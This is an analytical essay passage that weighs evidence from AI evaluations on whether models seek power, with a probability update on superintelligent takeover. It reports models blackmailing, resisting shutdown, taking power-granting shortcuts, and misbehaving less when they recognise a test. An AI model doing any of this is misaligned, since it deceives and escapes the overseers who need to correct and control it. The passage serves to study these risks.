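Most of these tests can't distinguish an AI that would never seize power from one that is merely unable to. In the earlier calculation (p > s + c), the chance of success, p, is close to zero for any present model, so even a model with no aversion to seizing power won't try. The models in *SysAdmin* could easily have taken small amounts of power, but these would have been worth little to an agent whose job was over within 25 turns. Tarsney argues that the usefulness of power predicts behaviour best for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, and no test has given a model that chance.

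Azarm and colleagues suggest that the jobs in their tests may have been too short for instrumental convergence to appear, and they want tests that last days or weeks. Too few tests can also miss rare behavior. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 attempts, but a model that took them 1.8 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of taking none. A few thousand tests could easily miss something that happens once in 100,000 tasks, and companies run far more tasks than that.

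Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. In Anthropic's *agentic misalignment*, the study that included the blackmail tests, a model misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more often than researchers can detect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 records, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it. But Biyani and colleagues' tests based on real developers' conversations were harder to recognise as tests than their others, yet models didn't disobey most often in them.

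The evidence is mixed on whether power-seeking increases as models become more capable. Schlatter and colleagues found the most resistance to shutdown in the most capable models they tested. But in *Instrumental Choices*, two of the strongest models took no shortcuts, and in *ShutdownMod*, the small Qwen model behaved worst. Greater capability might make power-seeking more likely by helping a model find shortcuts, or less likely by helping it finish the task honestly.

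Even so, the low rates are evidence against the claim that AI seeks power by default, which Thorstad separates from the more modest claim that power is useful. If present agents generally pursued useful power, we would expect them to do so often in *SysAdmin*, where power was both useful and easy to get, but human reviewers confirmed that they did so in only about one job in 70. Carlsmith's complaint that pessimists learn from AI's failures but not its successes applies here.

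The tests may not show what the models would do by default, because developers have trained them not to seek power. But that means the training works, at least in ordinary situations, and nobody is planning to release a superintelligence without any such training. A better argument for the claim is that AI will seek power only once it can win.

Suppose that before seeing any tests, someone is 40 percent confident that capable AI seeks power whenever power is useful, 30 percent confident that it does so only when it could take control for good, and 30 percent confident that it never does. Low rates of power seeking in tests would have a probability of perhaps 5 percent on the first view but would be expected on the other two. After seeing low rates, this person should give the first view about 3 percent and each of the others about 48 percent. The probability that a superintelligence able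 to take control would try to do so falls from 70 percent to about 52 percent. More tests of the same kind could hardly reduce it further, because the other two views imply the same behavior in any AI too weak to take control for good.
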